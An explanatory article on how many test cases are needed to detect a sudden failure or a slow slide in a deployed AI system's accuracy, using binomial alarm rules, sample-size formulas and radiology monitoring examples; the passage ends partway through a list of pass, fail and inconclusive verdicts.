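# How many test cases it takes to detect a decline in an AI system's accuracy

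## What a fixed test set can detect

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that does repetitive work, such as reading X-rays or sorting insurance claims, is usually tested for accuracy before it goes into service, but its accuracy can fall later. A common way to check for a decline is to rerun the system at intervals on a fixed set of cases whose correct answers experts have already settled, and count the mistakes. This takes little of the experts' time, because they settle the answers only once. How much the method detects depends on the number of cases and the reason for the decline.

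Five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand urge regulators to make sure that every AI tool comes with a plan for checking its quality after approval. Their joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), gives two examples of such checks. One is to track how often the tool reports a given diagnosis each month and raise an alert when the count leaves its normal range. The other is to routinely rerun the tool on "a constant reserved held-out set" of test cases, which the developers kept out of its training, to rule out "major deviations" on cases already known to be difficult or borderline.

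Brady and colleagues give hospitals different advice in the same statement. They say hospitals should expect even a locked algorithm, one that stays the same after release, to lose accuracy as patients, scanners and imaging protocols change. They therefore recommend re-evaluating each tool at least once a year and using a newly assembled set of local cases for such periodic checks.

Later guidance covers local monitoring in more detail. The Royal College of Radiologists (2026), in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, which went out for public consultation in August 2025, tells British departments to audit AI outputs against a reference standard such as pathology results and to track how often staff and the AI disagree. It also tells them to watch for shifts in patients or referrals that may affect performance "even when the AI itself has not changed".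 Departments must keep an inventory of software versions and installation dates, which lets them match a change in results to an update. In the United States, the *ACR SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence*, a joint document from the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), covers local acceptance testing and monitoring in real use. The ACR's Council approved it at its 2026 meeting, according to the college's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*.

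### A system that slides from 90% to 87%

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a month. Its owner tests it with *known-answer cases*, which are inputs whose correct output is known independently of the system, for instance from a biopsy or from experts who never saw the system's answer. A *fixed test set* is a collection of these cases that the owner keeps unchanged and reruns at intervals. The system got 90% of cases right when the owner accepted it. This is its *baseline accuracy*, against which the owner compares later runs.

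A *sudden failure* is a large drop that happens at once, such as from 90% to 50%, which would raise monthly errors from 1,000 to 5,000. A *slide* is a fall of a few percentage points, usually the sum of several small changes. A slide from 90% to 87% would raise monthly errors from 1,000 to 1,300. An employee who sees 100 of the cases each month would see about 13 errors instead of 10, but the count varies by that much from month to month by chance.

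The people who work with the system also correct it. An *override* is a person's decision to replace or reject the system's output on a live case, and an *accepted output* is one the responsible person let stand. The *catch rate* is the share of the system's errors on live cases that people override. At a catch rate of 60%, people would override 600 of the original 1,000 monthly errors and accept the other 400. In an *override review*, experts examine every overridden case to determine whether the AI system was wrong. Under some conditions, this review gives an earlier warning than a test set does.

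### Changes in the system and changes in the cases

Accuracy can fall because the system has changed. The vendor may release a new version of the model, or engineers may retrain it on new data. Somebody may edit the prompt, the written instructions that a language model receives with each case. Engineers may also compress the model by storing its numbers at lower precision to make it cheaper to run, or replace the software that prepares each input. Such changes are routine. Commercial mammography models, for example, receive regular updates, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

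A fixed test set is well suited to detecting changes of this kind because the cases are the same before and after, so any difference in the results comes from the system. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a hospital that updated a tool for measuring lung nodules on CT scans. Staff noticed odd results soon afterwards, and an internal audit compared the two versions on the same scans. The versions disagreed about the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up. The hospital would have needed scans with known answers to tell which version was more accurate.

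When the correct answers are known, a *flip* is a case scored right in one run and wrong in the other. The *flip rate* is the share of cases that flip in either direction. Suppose the example system scores 900 out of 1,000 before an update. Afterwards, 60 cases flip from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. The flip rate is 9%, and the score falls to 870, or 87%.

Accuracy can also fall without any change to the system, because the incoming cases change. In breast screening, the images change surprisingly often. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) reports technical data collected from 498 British mammography systems between January 2023 and February 2024. The systems included seven models. Each model was in use with two to seven versions of the acquisition software and several image-processing settings, and some clinics had their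 own settings. A physics department that tested one manufacturer's machines over 14 years found two to six software versions in use among them at any one time.

### Why the stored score does not move

Take a deterministic system, one that always gives the same output for the same input, and suppose that nobody changes it. Write x for a stored input, y for its established answer and f(x) for the system's output. The score on a fixed test set of n cases is

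score = (number of cases in which f(x) = y) ÷ n

A fixed test set keeps the same inputs and correct answers, so an unchanged deterministic system gets the same score on every run. If it gets 900 of 1,000 cases right on the first run, it gets 900 right on the fiftieth. The score does not depend on live cases, so the test cannot detect a decline in accuracy on them. Enlarging the set to 100,000 cases would not help, because the score would still be the same on every run.

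Live accuracy depends on the mix of cases. Suppose the example system gets 95% of routine cases right and 70% of difficult ones, and that 20% of its work was difficult when its owner accepted it:

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 70% = 90%

Over the following year the difficult share rises to 32%:

0.68 × 95% + 0.32 × 70% = 87%

The system is no worse at either kind of case than before, but it now makes 300 more errors a month. It still scores 90% on a fixed test set with the old mix of cases.

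Many systems built on language models choose their words partly at random, so their scores vary from run to run. While the system stays the same, the scores vary around a constant average, and this variation is unrelated to what is happening to live cases.

Testing on fresh cases can still miss a decline in accuracy if the owner selects them by an old quota. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, imagine a hospital with 90% male patients that checks an algorithm on 90 men and 10 women each month. If the algorithm is right for 90% of the men and 80% of the women, the monthly sample scores 89%, which matches live accuracy. If the population then shifts to 90% women, live accuracy falls to 81%, but a sample drawn by the old quota still scores 89%.

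But a change in the incoming cases does not always lower accuracy. Kore and colleagues also studied 239,235 chest X-rays from an Ontario hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. A statistical comparison of the images and the model's outputs detected the change, with some delay, but the model's average performance hardly changed. The evidence on performance is limited because software extracted the correct answers from radiologists' reports. Still, a change in the inputs is better treated as a reason to retest than as proof of a decline.

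### The mammography upgrade

The Royal College of Radiologists describes a case in which the distinction determined what a test could have found. A breast-screening site used a commercial AI tool that scores each set of images and recommends recalling the woman for further examination when the score passes a threshold. After a routine software upgrade to the mammography system, which takes and processes the X-rays, the tool's recall rate tripled. Analysis traced the rise to changes in contrast and image processing. A new threshold, calibrated for the upgraded software, brought the recall rate back to what clinicians expected, and the tool kept its high sensitivity to cancer. Mackenzie and colleagues, who appear to describe the same episode, put the rise at about fourfold and add that people could hardly see the difference in the images.

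Suppose the site had kept 1,000 images from before the upgrade, and the tool had flagged 120 of them. If the site had rerun the same tool on those images the day after the upgrade, with the same threshold, the tool would have flagged the same 120. It would have flagged about 360 of 1,000 comparable images from the upgraded machines. The old processing software had already processed the stored images, so a rerun would have skipped the step that had changed.

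A stored case tests only the steps it is run through again. If the site had kept the raw detector data and run it through the new processing software before the AI tool, the stored cases might well have revealed the problem. Mackenzie and colleagues point out that clinics seldom keep unprocessed mammography data for long, so they rarely have that option.

Brady and colleagues attribute the episode to an update of the AI tool. If so, a fixed set of stored images would have been the right test, because the updated tool would have processed the old files differently. The College, like Mackenzie and colleagues, attributes it to a change in the imaging software, which a test on the old files could not have detected.

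Counting alone would have revealed the tripling, even if none of the correct answers were known. The College suggests tracking between full audits the share of cases that an AI tool flags, much like the monthly diagnosis counts in the 2024 statement. A rising count could mean that the tool's performance has changed or that more women with cancer are attending. Testing the tool on newly acquired images with established answers can help distinguish between these explanations.

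New images can reveal a problem that a large test on stored images did not. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography system on 115,973 stored mammograms from five National Health Service screening services, and the system detected more cancers than the first human reader. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 incoming cases at 12 sites, without letting it influence care. The incoming data differed enough from the stored data that the system needed a new threshold.

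### False alarms and missed declines

Even when a test set contains the right kind of case, its score depends partly on luck, because the set is only a sample of the cases the system might be given and a different sample could produce a different score. If a system is right 90% of the time, it will get between 84 and 96 answers right on about 97% of random 100-case sets. A score of 87 could therefore result from a decline in accuracy to 87% or from an unlucky draw.

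The owner therefore has to decide how low a score must be to signal a decline, and any such rule will sometimes be wrong. The *false-alarm rate* is the probability that a check signals a decline when accuracy has not changed. *Power* is the probability that it signals a decline of a stated size when that decline has happened. For the example system, the owner accepts a false-alarm rate of 5% and wants 80% power to detect a decline to 87%. The test is one-sided, so only a fall in the score can signal a change.

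| Result of the check | Accuracy is still 90% | Accuracy has fallen to 87% |
|---|---|---|
| Signals a decline | False alarm: 5% | Decline detected: 80% (power) |
| Signals nothing | Correct silence: 95% | Decline missed: 20% |

Each column adds up to 100%. A more sensitive alarm raises both figures in the top row, increasing power but also the false-alarm rate. To increase power at the same false-alarm rate with the same kind of test, the owner needs more cases.

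The number of cases needed depends on the size of the drop, the baseline accuracy, the false-alarm rate and the power. A three-point drop is easier to detect when errors are rare. A fall from 99% to 96% quadruples the errors, while a fall from 60% to 57% raises them only from 40 in every 100 cases to 43. A few dozen cases are enough to detect a fall from 90% to 50%, but detecting a fall from 90% to 87% takes hundreds or thousands. For an existing test set, the same calculation can give the *smallest detectable drop*, which is the smallest fall that the test detects with the chosen power and false-alarm rate. If the test detects no decline, accuracy may still have fallen by less than that amount.

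Published guidance gives hospitals little help in choosing the number of test cases. The Brady and colleagues statement calls for "an appropriate number of clinical cases". *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 39 sources on monitoring methods, found by searching the literature up to November 2023. Only one was a guideline, and it had limited advice on measures and statistics. The College's March 2026 guidance leaves local governance meetings to set the audit frequency, sample size and escalation threshold in proportion to clinical risk and workload.

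Local discretion has some justification, since a missed collapsed lung does more harm than a misfiled letter and a small department cannot audit thousands of scans. But a department still has to work out whether a change in its audit results could be due to chance. The College suggests that a rise in the rate of disagreement between the AI and staff from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits could prompt a targeted review. With 100 cases in each audit, that is a rise from three disagreements to eight. If the true rate had been 5.5% all along, chance would produce a rise of at least five percentage points about one time in twelve. With 1,000 cases in each audit, chance would almost never do so.

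## How many cases detect a sudden failure

The quickest way to detect a sudden failure is to check a small random sample of recent work. Suppose the owner of the example system randomly selects 20 cases from the past week, has experts determine the correct outputs, and counts the system's errors. The system would make two errors on average at 90% accuracy, and ten if its accuracy had fallen to 50%. Chance alone rarely produces a difference that large, and the binomial distribution gives the exact probabilities.

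### Building the alarm rule

Let p be the probability that the system gets a case wrong, and n the number of cases. The probability of exactly k errors is

P(k errors) = [n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The part in square brackets is the number of ways to place k errors among n cases. To set the alarm, the owner enters the baseline error rate, p = 0.10, and adds up the probabilities from k errors to n.

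| Errors in 20 cases | Probability if accuracy is still 90% |
|---|---|
| 3 or more | 32.3% |
| 4 or more | 13.3% |
| 5 or more | 4.3% |
| 6 or more | 1.1% |

The check signals a decline at five or more errors, the lowest threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate under 5%. In a spreadsheet, 1-BINOM.DIST(4,20,0.1,TRUE) gives the false-alarm rate of 4.3%. To find the power, which is the chance of detecting a drop, the owner replaces 0.1 with the error rate expected after the drop. With 20 cases, the power is 99% for a fall in accuracy to 50%, 76% for a fall to 70%, 37% for a fall to 80% and 11% for the slide to 87%.

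The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| Cases | Alarm at | False-alarm rate | Power, fall to 50% | to 70% | to 80% | to 87% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 errors | 3.8% | 86% | 45% | 20% | 7% |
| 20 | 5 errors | 4.3% | 99% | 76% | 37% | 11% |
| 25 | 6 errors | 3.3% | 99.8% | 81% | 38% | 10% |
| 30 | 7 errors | 2.6% | 99.9% | 84% | 39% | 9% |
| 40 | 8 errors | 4.2% | over 99.9% | 94% | 56% | 14% |

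Detecting a fall in accuracy to 50% with 80% power takes at least eight cases, and detecting a fall to 70% takes at least 25. Power against the slide dips between 20 and 30 cases because the alarm has to be set at a whole number of errors. With 30 cases, an alarm at six errors would have a false-alarm rate of 7.3%, so the owner has to wait for seven, which makes the rule stricter than necessary.

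Factories have long used this method to decide whether to accept a delivery. *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a plan in which an inspector examines 52 items and accepts the lot if at most three are defective. The inspector would accept 93% of lots with 3% defective items and 22% of lots with 10% defective items. To design such a plan, the inspector sets the risk of a false alarm and the risk of missing a bad lot, then solves two equations for the sample size and the number of defective items to allow. The equations have no direct solution, so a computer tries one sample size after another.

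The formula assumes that the owner knows the baseline and draws the cases independently. If accuracy was 85% all along and the acceptance test overestimated it by chance, the 20-case check will give an alarm 17% of the time even though accuracy hasn't declined. Twenty consecutive cases from one clinic may share a single cause of error, so a random draw from the whole week is safer.

The cases also have to be new for each test, because an unchanged deterministic system repeats its errors on a fixed set. One set of 20 might start with no errors and another with four. If five errors signal a failure, the system could make four new errors on the first set without being flagged, but none on the second. For a fixed set, it is better to compare the runs case by case.

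Accuracy sometimes drops far enough for a 20-case check to detect. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June (summarised in *PromptResponse*, 2026). If an alarm is raised at seven or more errors in 20 questions, the false-alarm rate at the 84% baseline is 3%. This check would have detected the fall 93% of the time, provided that the questions were about prime numbers.

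### Faults that break only some kinds of case

A fault may leave most of the system's work unaffected. For example, an update might cause errors only on handwritten claims, or only on images from one make of scanner. The owner then needs enough test cases to be reasonably sure of including an affected one.

If a share f of live cases is affected, a randomly chosen case is unaffected with probability 1 − f, and n such cases are all unaffected with probability (1 − f)^n. The owner wants that probability to be at most 5%:

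(1 − f)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − f)

| Share of cases affected | Cases needed to include at least one with 95% probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The value of f changed greatly during a fault at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a routing error on 5 August 2025 began sending about 0.8% of requests for one model to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. At 0.8%, a tester would have needed 373 random requests for a 95% chance of including an affected one. In the worst hour, 18 would have been enough. But follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first, so 18 messages in one conversation would have been a much weaker test than 18 separate conversations.

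A sample that includes an affected case may still not trigger the alarm. Suppose a fault makes the system fail every case of a type that makes up 10% of the work. Accuracy falls from 90% to 81%, and the 20-case check has only a 33% chance of detecting the drop. If the fault causes half of the affected cases to fail, those failures make up 5% of the work, and the owner needs 59 cases rather than 29 for a 95% chance of including one. Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake.

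Testing one kind of case at a time makes such faults much easier to detect. Suppose handwritten claims are 10% of the work and an update cuts accuracy on them from 90% to 50%. Overall accuracy falls only to 86%, and a test of 20 random claims would raise an alarm 14% of the time, compared with 99% for a test of 20 handwritten claims. *CASPER* (2026), a study of testing for systems built on language models, also uses groups of similar cases, called slices. It cites Ma and colleagues, who argue that single cases are too fine a unit for tracking declines and the overall score is too coarse. Each extra group adds false alarms, though, so the owner has to choose a few that matter.

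Adding test cases doesn't help if the test never creates the conditions for the fault. In March 2026, Anthropic made a change to Claude Code, its programming tool, that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, which made the tool forgetful. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use. A test that starts a new session and finishes within minutes cannot trigger this fault, even with thousands of cases.

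### What a run without errors rules out

The same equation, solved for the error rate instead of the number of cases, gives an upper limit after a run with no errors. If the true error rate is p, a run of n cases is free of errors with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest p at which this still happens 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly −ln(0.05) ÷ n. Since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, the limit is about 3 ÷ n, which is called the *rule of three*. After 100 cases without an error, the owner can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%, and after 300 cases, below about 1%. The exact formula also works for other confidence levels, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* notes. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6 ÷ n.

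The approximation is rough for small sets. For 20 cases it gives 15%, while the exact limit is 13.9%. The slide to 87% accuracy falls within that limit, so a perfect score on 20 cases doesn't rule it out. At 87%, the system would still get all 20 right about 6% of the time.

Drug researchers use the rule when a trial finds no instances of a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that they can apply it within subgroups such as age bands, and an AI system's owner can do the same with types of test case. If 300 cases produce no errors but only 15 of them are handwritten, the limit for handwritten cases is 18%, not 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects. For an AI system, that means checking that the scoring would have detected an error.

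### Cases the system has always passed

The owner can avoid most of the uncertainty about baseline errors by keeping a fixed test set of cases that the system has passed in every run. With a deterministic system, a single failure then proves that something in the system or its test setup has changed. If a change breaks 10% of the cases the system used to pass, a set of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

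Software teams call this a regression set. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends a pass rate of nearly 100% for such a set, and suggests that teams new to testing start with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures. According to the article, small samples can detect the effects of early changes to a system because those effects tend to be large, but mature systems may need larger sets.

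This set can reveal cases that an update broke but not cases that it fixed, so a failure in it does not establish that overall accuracy has fallen. In the earlier example, an update broke 60 of 900 previously correct cases and fixed 30 others. A set of 44 always-passed cases would have a 95% chance of including a broken one, and the chance would be the same if the update had fixed 60 cases and left accuracy at 90%. The cases are also easier than average, because the owner chose ones the system had passed, so a fault that affects only difficult work may not appear.

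The method fails when outputs vary from run to run. Suppose each of 50 cases has a 99% chance of passing. All 50 pass with probability 0.99^50, or 61%, so even when nothing is wrong, the owner would investigate after 39% of runs. Even a case that has passed ten times in a row could have a failure rate of up to 26%, by the exact formula above. In *Building an internal agent*, the engineer who writes as lethain found that the signal was strong when all his tests passed or all failed, but most runs fell in between.

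Setting a language model's *temperature* to zero, so that in theory it always chooses the most probable next word, reduces the variation but may not remove it. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on eight tasks at this setting. On some tasks, accuracy varied by as much as 15% between runs. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs to 99.6% of questions in a logic task, but to only 50% in college mathematics. These are older models, but the main cause is how providers run them. Thinking Machines Lab, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, traces most of the variation to server load, which changes how many requests the server processes together and can slightly change the arithmetic.

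An owner who runs the model on their own servers may be able to remove this source of variation. Atil and colleagues got identical results from a small Llama model on their own hardware after switching off the speed optimisations. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program that serves language models. The mode slows SGLang by about 34% on average.

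Other owners can run the set several times on an unchanged system and remove the cases whose score changes between runs. They should compare scores rather than wording, because outputs can differ and still be correct. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 produced 6 to 11 different versions of the code per experiment at temperature zero, and every version was correct.

Rerunning each failed case also reduces false alarms. If a case passes 99% of the time and its runs are independent, it fails twice in a row once in 10,000 tries, so a set of 50 such cases would raise a false alarm about 0.5% of the time. But ignoring failures that don't repeat can hide a real intermittent fault. For example, one of Anthropic's 2025 bugs could make a prompt fail on one request and work on the next.

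### How often to run the set and how to confirm an alarm

Detecting a sudden failure depends partly on running the test set whenever something changes. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes an automatic rerun after any change to the model version, the prompt templates or the ranking of retrieved documents, and after major updates to the documents. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* adds scheduled runs, which can catch unannounced changes. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced change in the provider's infrastructure may be the cause, but ordinary variation could also explain a single failure.

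The interval between checks should depend on how much harm a failure does before the next check. In the example system, a collapse to 50% adds about 130 errors a day. If it begins at a random moment between checks, it causes an average of about 2,000 extra errors before the next check with monthly checks, 470 with weekly ones and 70 with daily ones. A daily run of a fixed set needs no new expert work. Twenty fresh cases a week need about 87 expert answers a month and, at the 4.3% false-alarm rate, produce about two false alarms a year. The test requests should go through the live system, because a separate test installation can miss faults in routing or server settings. After its 2025 faults, Anthropic decided to run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

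When the 20-case check gives an alarm, the owner can confirm it on 20 fresh cases. Rerunning the first 20 would add nothing for a deterministic system, because it would give the same answers. The simplest rule requires five or more errors in each set, but it is much less likely than the first check alone to detect a moderate drop.

Industrial inspectors often base the decision on the combined count from both samples instead. Under the US Department of Defense's *Double Sampling Plan* (1991), an inspector first examines 34 items from a lot of 401 to 10,000. The inspector accepts the lot if none is defective and rejects it if four or more are. If one to three are defective, the inspector examines 34 more and rejects the lot if the total number of defective items reaches four.

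Under a comparable rule for the example system, the owner would confirm the decline at once if the first set has eight or more errors. If it has five to seven, the owner would test the second set and confirm the decline if the two sets together have at least nine errors.

| Rule | False-alarm rate | Power, fall to 50% | to 70% | to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set, 5 or more errors | 4.3% | 99% | 76% | 37% |
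| 5 or more errors in both sets | 0.2% | 99% | 58% | 14% |
| Combined count | 0.9% | 99% | 74% | 27% |

The combined count removes about four-fifths of the false alarms and lowers the chance of detecting a fall in accuracy to 70% by only two percentage points. If the first set has eight or more errors, the owner does not need to wait for a second set. After a fall to 50%, the first set has at least eight errors 87% of the time.

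## How many cases detect a slide of a few points

A check of 20 fresh cases almost always detects a fall to 50% accuracy, but it detects a slide from 90% to 87% only 11% of the time. Scores on small samples vary by more than three points by chance. The standard deviation of the score, which measures this variation, is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) for a system with true accuracy p tested on n cases. At 90% accuracy, it is 6.7 percentage points with 20 cases, 3 with 100 and 0.95 with 1,000.

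### The formula for a known baseline

When the baseline is known and the test uses fresh, randomly chosen cases, the number needed is

n = (zα√(p0(1 − p0)) + zβ√(p1(1 − p1)))² ÷ (p0 − p1)²

- p0 is the baseline accuracy, here 0.90.
- p1 is the lower accuracy that the owner wants to detect, here 0.87.
- α is the false-alarm rate. zα is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed score exceeds with probability α, which is 1.645 for 5%.
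- β is the probability of missing the decline, or one minus the power. zβ is 0.842 for 80% power.

In a spreadsheet, NORM.S.INV(0.95) and NORM.S.INV(0.8) return the two z values.

The formula comes from placing an alarm line between the two accuracies. To keep false alarms at 5%, the line has to be 1.645 standard deviations below the 90% baseline. To detect the slide 80% of the time, it also has to be 0.842 standard deviations above 87%. With few cases, these two distances add up to more than the three-point gap. They shrink as n grows, and at 670 cases they add up to about three points, which puts the line at 88.1%.

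| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Drop in points | Fresh cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 69 |
| 85% | 5 | 253 |
| 87% | 3 | 670 |
| 88% | 2 | 1,471 |
| 89% | 1 | 5,728 |

Halving the drop roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it, because the formula divides by the square of the drop and its numerator hardly changes. At ten minutes of expert time per case, testing for the three-point slide takes about 112 hours. Testing for a one-point slide takes 955 hours and uses more than half of the example system's monthly cases.

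NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives the same formula for a factory's defect rate. In its example, detecting a rise in defects from 10% to 20% with 90% power takes 102 items. It also corrects for defects coming in whole numbers by adding 1 divided by the change in the rate, which raises the sample to 112. For the slide to 87%, the correction raises the sample from 670 cases to 704. Exact binomial probabilities support the larger figure. With 701 cases and an alarm at 84 errors, the false-alarm rate is 4.9% and the power is 80%. With 670 cases, an alarm strict enough to keep the false-alarm rate under 5% has 77% power.

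Like the binomial calculation, the formula assumes that cases are independent. Four images of the same patient give the owner less information than images of four patients, because the system often gets all four right or all four wrong. In simulations, Hong, Lim and Bae (2026, *Beyond Point Estimates*) found that methods ignoring such groups understate the uncertainty in a score. A common adjustment multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between their results. With four images per patient and a correlation of 0.3, the owner would need about 1,270 images instead of 670.

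### Higher baselines and stricter error rates

From a higher baseline, the same drops take fewer cases:

| Drop in points | Cases needed from a 95% baseline | Cases needed from a 98% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,118 | 1,398 |
| 2 | 822 | 391 |
| 3 | 383 | 191 |
| 5 | 150 | 80 |
| 10 | 44 | 26 |

The smallest figures are too low, because the normal approximation is poor when only one or two errors are expected. For a fall from 98% to 93%, the formula gives 80 cases. With 80 cases, the exact binomial calculation sets the alarm at five errors, which detects the fall only 67% of the time. For sets this small, the owner should use the binomial calculation instead of the formula.

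Percentage points can also be misleading when accuracy is high. The slide from 90% to 87% raises errors by 30%. The same rise in errors from a 98% baseline lowers accuracy only to 97.4%, and detecting that takes 3,685 cases.

Stricter error rates also cost cases. For the slide from 90% to 87%:

| False-alarm rate | 80% power | 90% power | 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 670 | 950 | 1,218 |
| 1% | 1,070 | 1,417 | 1,740 |

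A two-sided test, which also detects improvements, would need 843 cases at a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses the two-sided formula to plan a study of language models that judge the safety of other systems' outputs. The study needs 477 cases to detect a rise from 5% to 8% in the rate at which a judge changes its verdict, and it had that many for only one model. A one-sided test for the same change, listed in the table above as a fall from 95% to 92%, needs 383.

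### When the baseline is an estimate

The one-sample formula treats the baseline as a fixed number, which is correct if a contract or regulation sets that number, for example by requiring 90% accuracy. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this kind of test from one that compares a system with its own performance before deployment. In the second kind, the baseline is also an estimate from a sample. If the example system got 900 of 1,000 cases right at acceptance, its true accuracy could plausibly have been from 88% to 92%.

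For two separate samples of equal size, the number needed in each is approximately

n = (zα + zβ)² × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] ÷ (p0 − p1)²

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses this formula to test AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. For accuracies of 90% and 87%, the formula gives 1,396 cases in each sample. The common textbook version, which uses the average of the two accuracies to set the alarm line, gives 1,398. The two samples together need about four times as many cases as a test against a known baseline, because a second source of random variation roughly doubles the size of each sample and there are two samples.

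Some of the sample sizes in Bhardwaj's worked examples need recalculating before anyone uses them. To detect a fall from 90% to 80% with 90% power, the paper gives 109 runs for a fixed-size test, but the formula it cites gives 190. The figure of 109 is close to NIST's answer for a known baseline.

The two samples don't have to be the same size. A large acceptance test makes each later check cheaper:

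| Cases behind the baseline | Fresh cases needed later to detect the slide to 87% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 2,430 |
| 1,398 | 1,398 |
| 2,000 | about 1,060 |
| 5,000 | about 790 |
| Baseline known exactly | 670 |

If the baseline was measured on fewer than about 720 cases, no later sample is large enough to give 80% power, because the baseline alone is too uncertain.

Treating the first score as exact raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 12% when both samples are the same size. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) describes the same mistake in a test for changes in the mix of incoming cases, where it raises the rate from 5% to about 31.5% with five categories and samples of the same size. An acceptance score that was too high by luck also raises the risk of a false alarm at every later check.

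These sizes apply when the old and new versions run on separate samples of cases. Running both on the same cases usually takes far fewer, because the two-sample calculation then overstates the random variation in the difference (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026, *When LLMs get significantly worse*).

### What an existing set can detect

Many owners already have a test set and want to know what it is good for. They can fix n in the one-sample formula and solve for the drop. Near a 90% baseline, a quick approximation for the smallest detectable drop is

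(zα + zβ) × √(p0(1 − p0) ÷ n) ≈ 0.75 ÷ √n

This slightly understates the drop, because scores vary more as accuracy falls towards 50%. The table uses the full formula, which a spreadsheet can solve by trying successive values of p1.

| Fresh cases | Smallest detectable drop from 90% | Chance of detecting the slide to 87% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.2 points | 28% |
| 200 | 5.7 points | 42% |
| 300 | 4.6 points | 53% |
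| 500 | 3.5 points | 70% |
| 1,000 | 2.4 points | 91% |
| 2,000 | 1.7 points | 99% |

A set of 300 cases has only a 53% chance of detecting the three-point slide. This assumes an alarm threshold of 39 errors, which has a false-alarm rate of 5.5%. To keep that rate under 5%, the owner has to raise the threshold to 40 errors, which reduces the chance of detection to 46%.

AI researchers have often used test sets that were too small. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study by Card and colleagues of GLUE, a collection of language tests. They found that many of its test sets could not reliably detect the small improvements that researchers were reporting. The guide recommends calculating the number of cases before the evaluation and adding a margin, because a small pilot can understate how much the results vary. It also warns against paying for a test that can detect differences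 too small to affect any decision.

### Why silence from a small test is weak evidence

A result is *statistically significant* at the 5% level if it would trigger an alarm set to a 5% false-alarm rate. If a test shows no significant decline, accuracy may be stable, or the test may have been too small to detect a decline. With 100 cases, the example system would show no significant decline 95% of the time if its accuracy were still 90%, and 72% of the time if it had slid to 87%. Because the result is likely in both cases, it is only weak evidence that accuracy hasn't slid.

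Medical researchers have been making this mistake for decades. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which gave them a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with a difference in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

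Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs given after heart attacks. Only five found a significant benefit, but the combined results of all 24 showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Doctors were slow to recognise the benefit because most of the individual trials had seemed to find none.

Recent AI research has the same difficulty, and some authors acknowledge it. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) tested whether clarifying ambiguous stored memories changed how much they drift when a user moves between language models. On 172 items, the drift score changed by 0.009, which was not statistically significant. The study could reliably detect only changes of about 0.033 or more, and its authors estimate that they would need 10 to 15 times as many items to detect a change of 0.009. They therefore conclude that there may be no effect, or one too small for their sample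 to detect.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

A test report that allows only pass or fail can't describe such results, so Bhardwaj adds a third verdict, *inconclusive*. The rule for choosing a verdict uses a minimum acceptable accuracy, which the owner sets, and a *confidence interval*, a range around the score calculated so that, over many repeated tests, 95% of such ranges contain the true value.

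- Pass: the whole interval is at or above the minimum.
- Fail: the whole interval is below the minimum.
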